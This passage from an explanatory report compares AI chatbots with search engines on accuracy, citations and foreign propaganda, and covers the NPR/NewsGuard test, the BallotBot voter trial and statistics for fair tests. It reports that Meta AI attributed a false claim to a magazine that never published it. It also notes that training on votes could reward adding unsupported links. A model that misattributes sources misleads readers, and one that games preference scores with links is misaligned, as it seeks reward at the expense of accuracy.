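People are less strict about that last point when they rate actual answers. In the study by Stray and colleagues, readers found an answer that argued their own side about as fair as a balanced one. They may still have been honest in the poll, since someone who already accepts a conclusion has little reason to look for what the answer left out.

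Fluency doesn't help people judge whether an assistant's answer is correct, because wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, and length can mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but an overconfident model expresses little doubt for them to go on.

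The best-known preference data on citations come from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to a public website put questions to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The dataset has more than 24,000 paired conversations and about 12,000 votes. Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Training a model on such votes could therefore raise its score by making it add more links, without making its claims more accurate.

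The votes are of some use as a guide to quality. On questions that needed a search, models relying on memory alone did worse, as we would expect if votes reflected quality. But a model without search also has no links to show, so part of that result could come from the same preference for citations. Finding out whether preferred answers are more accurate requires checking their claims as well as counting votes.

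In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines. Those shares include people who never use the tool for news. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of those users said they did so, although people may overstate how often they click. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify something.

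### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR and NewsGuard ran one of the few direct comparisons between assistants and search engines in July 2026. As Huo describes, they took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had pushed since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

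NewsGuard manually entered the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries from the first three. It then checked whether each AI answer opened by challenging the story, assessed the premise or the sourcing anywhere, and reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that did all three "debunk", those that did none "fail", and the rest "muddled".

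In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the stories at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search pages failed to do so in 18 of 120 cases (15%) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The 62 AI summaries failed more often than the links did.

NPR had to score links and chatbots differently. A search page failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically, so one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass, though a user might well click on a false one. The rule for chatbots was also generous, because a muddled answer didn't count as failing to challenge the story. If it had, the chatbots' failure rate would have been about 25%, worse than the links' 15%.

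Meta AI gave a "muddled" answer when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the number. Someone who stopped reading before then would have come away with a false story attributed to a respectable source.

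The result also rests on only 15 stories. If one chatbot gets a story wrong, others may too, so 180 answers about 15 stories contain less information than 180 answers about 180 stories. The gap between 7% and 15% would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is usually enough to take seriously, if all the answers were independent. Including Yandex, a Russian search engine, could also have affected the result. If Yandex had produced 10 of the 18 failures, for instance, the other three engines would have failed on only 9% of pages.

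All 15 stories also had a NewsGuard fact-check. In separate research that Abu-Fadel summarises, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had. Chatbots would probably do worse on a rumour too new to have been fact-checked.

Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly did not debunk them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The point about rarity is fair, because the test measures how these tools perform when propagandists have written many of the relevant pages, which is not the case when someone looks up a minimum wage.

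Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode when he needs sources outside his field. One found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to go back over the evidence and sources, which should work better than asking it to confirm its answer.

### The BallotBot trial

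In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured what people got right after using the tools, whereas NPR judged what the tools displayed. In October 2024 the researchers recruited 1,463 California voters online and gave each a ballot proposition on raising the state minimum wage to $18, expanding rent control or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants, chosen at random, got the state's official voter guide as a web page. The others got BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide.

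Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions with the tool still open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and three required information from later in the guide.

| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions, correct | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions, correct | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
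| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |

The chatbot raised accuracy on in-depth questions by 13.7 percentage points, an 18% increase over the guide group's score, and cut errors by more than half. On basic questions, it made no detectable difference to accuracy, and people took slightly longer, presumably because typing a question is slower than reading the first page.

BallotBot users were also about half as likely as the guide group to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Their average confidence was about the same, but they were right more often. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving fewer wrong answers, rather than from being better at recognizing them.

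A week later, participants took another quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored the same. BallotBot had helped people find answers but not remember them. This matters more for people who read up beforehand and vote from memory than for those who fill in a ballot at home with the chatbot open. The trial found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

The design favoured the chatbot in one respect, because Ash and colleagues worded the questions so that searching the guide for a phrase wouldn't easily find the answer. Language models are good at matching a question to differently worded text. The participants were also unusually well educated. But GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so a stronger one might have helped more.

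The bigger limit is that BallotBot used one official document that covered every question. An assistant on the open web has to find the document first, and much of the error in election answers arises at that step. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot works better than scrolling when both use the same reliable text. It didn't include a search engine, so it can't show whether asking ChatGPT works better than searching Google. The quiz also tested knowledge of what the guide contained, including its arguments for and against, so a participant could score full marks without having received a fair account of whether $18 is a good idea.

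### Running a fair comparison

A better test would combine the strengths of the two by giving people a question and randomly assigning them an assistant, a search engine with its AI summaries, or a search engine without them. Each person would write an answer, and graders would mark it without knowing which tool the person had used. The graders could then apply the same standard to every tool, without having to decide how many good links a page must have.

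Testers should use questions that people actually ask and put the same ones to every tool in the same period. They should use the consumer app with its default settings and note the date and version. If they test through the developer interface instead, they could face the same objection that Anthropic made to the election audit.

Settled and contested questions need separate scores. Graders can mark answers to the settled questions, and people from both sides could rate answers to the contested ones, as in the approval studies. If testers average the two scores, courteous treatment of the debate can offset wrong wage figures.

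Comparisons should count abstentions separately from right and wrong answers. If a search engine's AI summary appears for 14 of 30 questions and is right on 12 of them, it is right 86% of the time when it appears but answers only 40% of all the questions correctly. Both figures are useful, and giving only one can make the product look excellent or terrible. Abstentions also matter when comparing results over time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots were more prone to repeating falsehoods about breaking news once they had stopped declining NewsGuard's prompts in 2025. Counting only the answered questions would have hidden the fact that the chatbots were answering more often.

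#### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an assistant gets 90% of the settled questions right and a search engine gets 84%. Whether that gap means anything depends on the number of questions, because a different selection would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies for this reason. If each tool gets its own random set of n questions, it is:

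SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.90, p₂ = 0.84 and n = 100, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009 + 0.001344), or 4.7 percentage points. The six-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, less than the roughly two that statisticians usually want before calling a difference statistically significant.

| Questions per tool | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Plausible range for the true gap (95%) |
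|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 1.3 | −3 to 15 points |
| 250 | 3.0 points | 2.0 | 0 to 12 points |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 2.8 | 2 to 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.0 | 3 to 9 points |

On 100 questions, the search engine could easily be the better tool. On 1,000, that is very unlikely.

Giving both tools the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which tool is more accurate. Suppose that on 100 shared questions the assistant alone is right on 8 and the search engine alone on 2. The gap is still six points, but its standard error falls to about 3.1, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors. If the split is 14 to 8 instead, the gap is back to 1.3 standard errors. Testers should therefore publish the result for each question as well as the two totals.

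Repeated runs are also necessary, since an assistant may answer the same question differently each time, but they can't replace new questions. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers. If m is the number of runs per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question, those answers are equivalent to about 1,000 / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.8, that is 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122. The nine extra runs of each question show how consistent the assistant is, but for comparing it with a search engine they add about as much as 22 new questions.
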